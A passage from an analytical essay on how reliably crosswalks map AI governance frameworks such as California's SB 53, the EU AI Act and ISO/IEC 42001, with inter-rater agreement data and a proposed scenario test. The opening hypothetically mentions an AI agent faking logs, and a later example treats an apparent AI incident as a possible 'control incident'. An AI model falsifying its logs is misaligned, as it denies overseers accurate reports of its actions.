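Two people who disagree about a diagnosis code can usually check the patient's chart, but the meaning of a legal term depends on an authority or a court, which may not decide until long after the mapping is finished. If a judge ruled that an AI agent's faked logs "demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk" even if the agent caused little harm, some rows about SB 53 could become wrong although neither of the mapped documents had changed.

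Legislatures change the documents too. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and two related terms. If the state accepts a federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, it must withdraw that acceptance once the rule no longer qualifies. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, cites Colorado's original AI Act, which recognized the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defense. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so anyone relying on that recognition had to check it again.

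Dhiman argues that AI crosswalks hide differences that no mapping can remove. The EU AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies responsible for them, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, and the AI RMF covers the process of managing risk. A company could therefore have a valid ISO certificate and still sell a system that breaks the law. Medical code systems differ less in this respect, because ICD and SNOMED CT both describe patients' conditions.

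The mapper's interests also differ. Medical mappers aren't always neutral, but a company that maps its own policy to a law gains from every match it finds. The people a wrong match would endanger usually have no say in the mapping.

### Better or worse than medicine?

The causes of medical mapping errors apply to AI frameworks better than the error rates do, because several of the causes are matters of logic. A match that holds in one direction may fail in the other, whether it concerns diabetes or incident reports. The meaning of a catch-all category depends on the categories around it, so mapping the Senate bill's "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner" requires reading the six behaviors listed before it. Expert review will probably help too, since experts caught software mistakes in several of the medical studies.

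There are good reasons to expect AI mappings to be more accurate than medical ones. With only 12 terms to map instead of 70,000 codes, a lawyer could spend a day on each term. AI frameworks often define their terms in full sentences, while a medical code may have only a short label. Some AI definitions are also copies of one another, such as those of "critical safety incident" in California, New York and Illinois.

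But for now, AI mappings probably do worse than medical ones on the terms that matter most. Doctors can recognize a broken arm without consulting ICD, whereas "severe scale" means little until someone defines how much harm counts as severe. Medical mappers also get more feedback, such as the sudden jump in asthma that led researchers to the misplaced codes. A wrong row in an AI crosswalk could go unnoticed for years because few incidents would test it. Errors are therefore likely to be rare where both documents give a number or share the same text, and common where either relies on a word such as "severe" or "meaningful".

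### How often people agree about AI documents

Several studies have measured agreement on related tasks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 large companies for the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that combines 74 earlier frameworks. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) had three readers judge AI systems' behavior against requirements drawn from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a US rule for brokers. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), two annotators judged how policies affected particular organizations. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies the causes of incidents at an AI service.

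| Study | What people had to decide | Items | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis and colleagues | Whether the system met a requirement, failed it or fell outside it | 75 | 0.49–0.60 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk | Sample of 500 | 0.43–0.72 |
| *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* | Benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain | 90 | 0.60 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Kinds of response to an incident | – | 0.76 |
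| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Which of four technical or operational causes | 31 | 0.89 |

Agreement was highest for the service incidents, where the categories were concrete and the raters had refined their rulebook on a pilot sample. For incident responses, the overall figure was 0.76, but agreement varied a lot between categories. Kappa was only 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections".

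In two of the studies, people disagreed most about whether a category applied at all. The annotators of AI policies agreed on 39 of the 41 cases in which each chose either benefit or harm, but on only 26 of the other 49. The readers in Pitis and colleagues' study agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether a system had met a requirement. They agreed much less on whether a system that hadn't met the requirement had violated it or was never subject to it.

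The readers then judged 35 of the disputed items again, this time with the conditions that trigger each rule, and kappa reached 0.73 to 0.91. The conditions probably helped, but the readers were co-authors who had already seen the items. Agreement also tends to rise on a second judgment when items were chosen because people disagreed about them, even without new information.

Choosing among many categories is harder still. Saeri and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's lists of risks by dividing the number of risks both chose by the number either chose. If one person picks fraud and privacy and the other picks fraud and discrimination, the overlap is one third. The average ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across pairs of people. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people who tagged five AI incidents had a higher average overlap, 0.71, but disagreed most about the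 harm. That could cause problems for reporting rules, which often depend on the harm.

The most relevant test for laws comes from the AGORA archive, whose staff label each document from a set of 77 codes for risks, harms and kinds of rule. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement was 91.4%, with a chance-corrected score of 0.83. For the code with the lowest agreement, the figures were 71.4% and 0.43.

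The corrected scores match what raw agreement of 91.4% and 71.4% would give if coders agreed by chance half the time. For 91.4%, the calculation is (0.914 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.83. But the answers were heavily skewed, which makes chance agreement more likely. If each code applied to 15% of documents, coders would agree by chance about 75% of the time, and raw agreement of 91.4% would give a kappa of about 0.66. The archive's annotators also discussed disagreements within each pair, so people working alone would probably agree less. AGORA's page for SB 53 lists its labels as awaiting review by a second editor.

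### Software and scorecards

Language models can label documents much faster than people can, but they can also introduce false matches. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the risks they cover. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six people on six documents. The results listed "governance failure" among the risks covered most, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that this finding can't be used because the model misapplied the category. It also found that the model tends to label documents as covering a risk when they contain governance-related language, which is the same mistake as matching two terms by name.

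In Saeri and colleagues' study, a model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88. This suggests that the model's labels were fairly consistent with human judgment, but it doesn't show that they were correct. A person still made the final decision about each company and risk.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, tested software on crosswalks directly. Five models compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other documents, rating similarity on 15 topics from 0 to 5. The results depended substantially on which model did the rating. Three experts rated two of the comparisons, and their scores were mostly similar to one another's. The models differed from the experts by 1 to 2 points on average, and a two-point difference is enough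 to change "largely aligned" to "limited overlap".

The experts worked from software-written summaries, so they might have agreed less after reading the documents themselves. A similarity score also doesn't show which document is broader, which a company trying to comply needs to know. Two documents could score 4 whether the first was slightly broader or slightly narrower than the second.

Scorecards of company frameworks provide less evidence about agreement. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks, one researcher scored each criterion, two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process probably improved the scores, but it doesn't show how often independent scorers would agree. The team acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about, for example, whether a framework deserves 25% or 50% on a criterion. With 65 criteria,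 one such change moves a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points on average. Three such changes could move Google DeepMind, at 20%, ahead of Meta, at 21%.

AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though it also considered evidence outside the frameworks. SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues' organization, had helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. SaferAI disclosed this, but a second, independent set of scores would be more reassuring.

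### A test that researchers could run now

Researchers could measure how often an AI crosswalk is wrong without waiting for more real incidents. They would write short scenarios, ask people to classify each one under several frameworks, and check whether the crosswalk's mapping relations rule out any of the resulting classifications.

| Relation of A to B in the crosswalk | Verdicts that contradict it |
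|---|---|
| Exact | Yes under one definition, no under the other |
| Narrower | Yes under A, no under B |
| Broader | No under A, yes under B |
| No match | Yes under both |
| Overlapping | None from a single scenario |

For example, a crosswalk might record SB 53's "critical safety incident" and the federal "control incident" as an exact match. If readers decided that Anthropic's 20 visa applications were a control incident but not a critical safety incident, that row would be wrong. No single scenario could prove a row marked "overlapping" wrong, so mappers could make their crosswalk look better by overusing that label. Researchers should count those rows separately.

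The test could work like this:

1. The mapper finishes the crosswalk and records the version of each document.
2. Other people write the scenarios, changing one fact at a time, such as whether anyone was injured.
3. Each reader uses the full text of only one framework, so that a shared word can't influence the verdict under another.
4. The reader decides whether the definition applies to this kind of case, and then whether the case meets it. "Not enough information" is an allowed answer.
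5. Three readers judge each scenario under each definition, and the majority decides.
6. A senior reviewer checks every verdict that contradicts the crosswalk.

Step 4 separates the two questions that Pitis and colleagues' readers found hard to tell apart. The extra answer matters because written scenarios often leave out details a definition depends on. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), experts didn't have enough information to assign a risk level to 14 of 138 uses of AI, but a language model labeled all 14 low risk. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which turns policies into rules that software can check, has two other useful safeguards. Its raters practice on 30 items first, and 5% of their later assignments are items with known answers, which show whether their standards are drifting.

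The senior reviewer is necessary because readers make mistakes. If each reader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, then with one reader per framework, two verdicts that should match will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With three readers per framework, the majority is right about 97% of the time, which cuts the false differences to about 5%. But if researchers tried 20 scenarios on a correct "exact" row, they would still have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false contradiction.

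Five frameworks form ten pairs, so five terms that all of them use would give 50 rows to test. Testing 20 scenarios per term with three readers per definition would require 1,500 verdicts. At three minutes each, that would take 75 hours, which a small research team could manage.

If 15 of the 50 rows were wrong, the error rate would be 30%. Pitis and colleagues use the Wilson method to calculate confidence intervals for their error rates, and it works here too:

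interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.30, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives (0.338 ± 0.133) / 1.077, or about 19% to 44%. That range would show that errors were common, but not whether the crosswalk was better or worse than a medical one. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 320 rows. Even if none of the 50 rows were wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

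The real uncertainty would be larger because the rows aren't independent. Each definition appears in four rows, so readers who misunderstood one definition could judge all four wrongly. The readers' verdicts also wouldn't have legal force. Researchers could include the Hugging Face incident, which has an official answer under SB 53, to see whether the readers reach the same answer.

### What each error costs

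A false match hides a gap in protection. If a provider treats red teaming by ordinary users as the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, it may release a model that nobody has tried to attack. A missed match usually just leads to duplicate work. Dhiman describes companies that keep separate AI inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports for different frameworks because nobody has connected them.

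How sure a mapper should be before recording a match depends on these two costs. Let F be the cost of a false match, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that the match is right. Recording it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M. Recording the match is therefore worthwhile only if:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed match would cost a company $50,000 in duplicate work, and a false match would cost society an average of $950,000. The mapper should then record a match only when at least 95% sure it is right. But if the company would bear only $50,000 of the cost of a false match, it would save money on average by recording any match that was more likely right than wrong. A mapper who was honest about the probabilities could therefore still accept far too many matches from the public's point of view.

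Missed matches do some harm, since staff who fill in the same form twice have less time to test models. But reports under SB 53 are short and exempt from public records requests, so a developer risks little by reporting a doubtful case. Too many such reports could make the serious ones harder to spot, but California is far from receiving that many.

Errors that make frameworks look more alike than they are therefore deserve the most attention. Two examples are the MIT model's tendency to count mere governance language as coverage and The Art of Service's count of zero "gaps found". When mappers are unsure whether a pair matches exactly, they can leave the relation unspecified and record the doubt, so that anyone who relies on the row knows to read both definitions.
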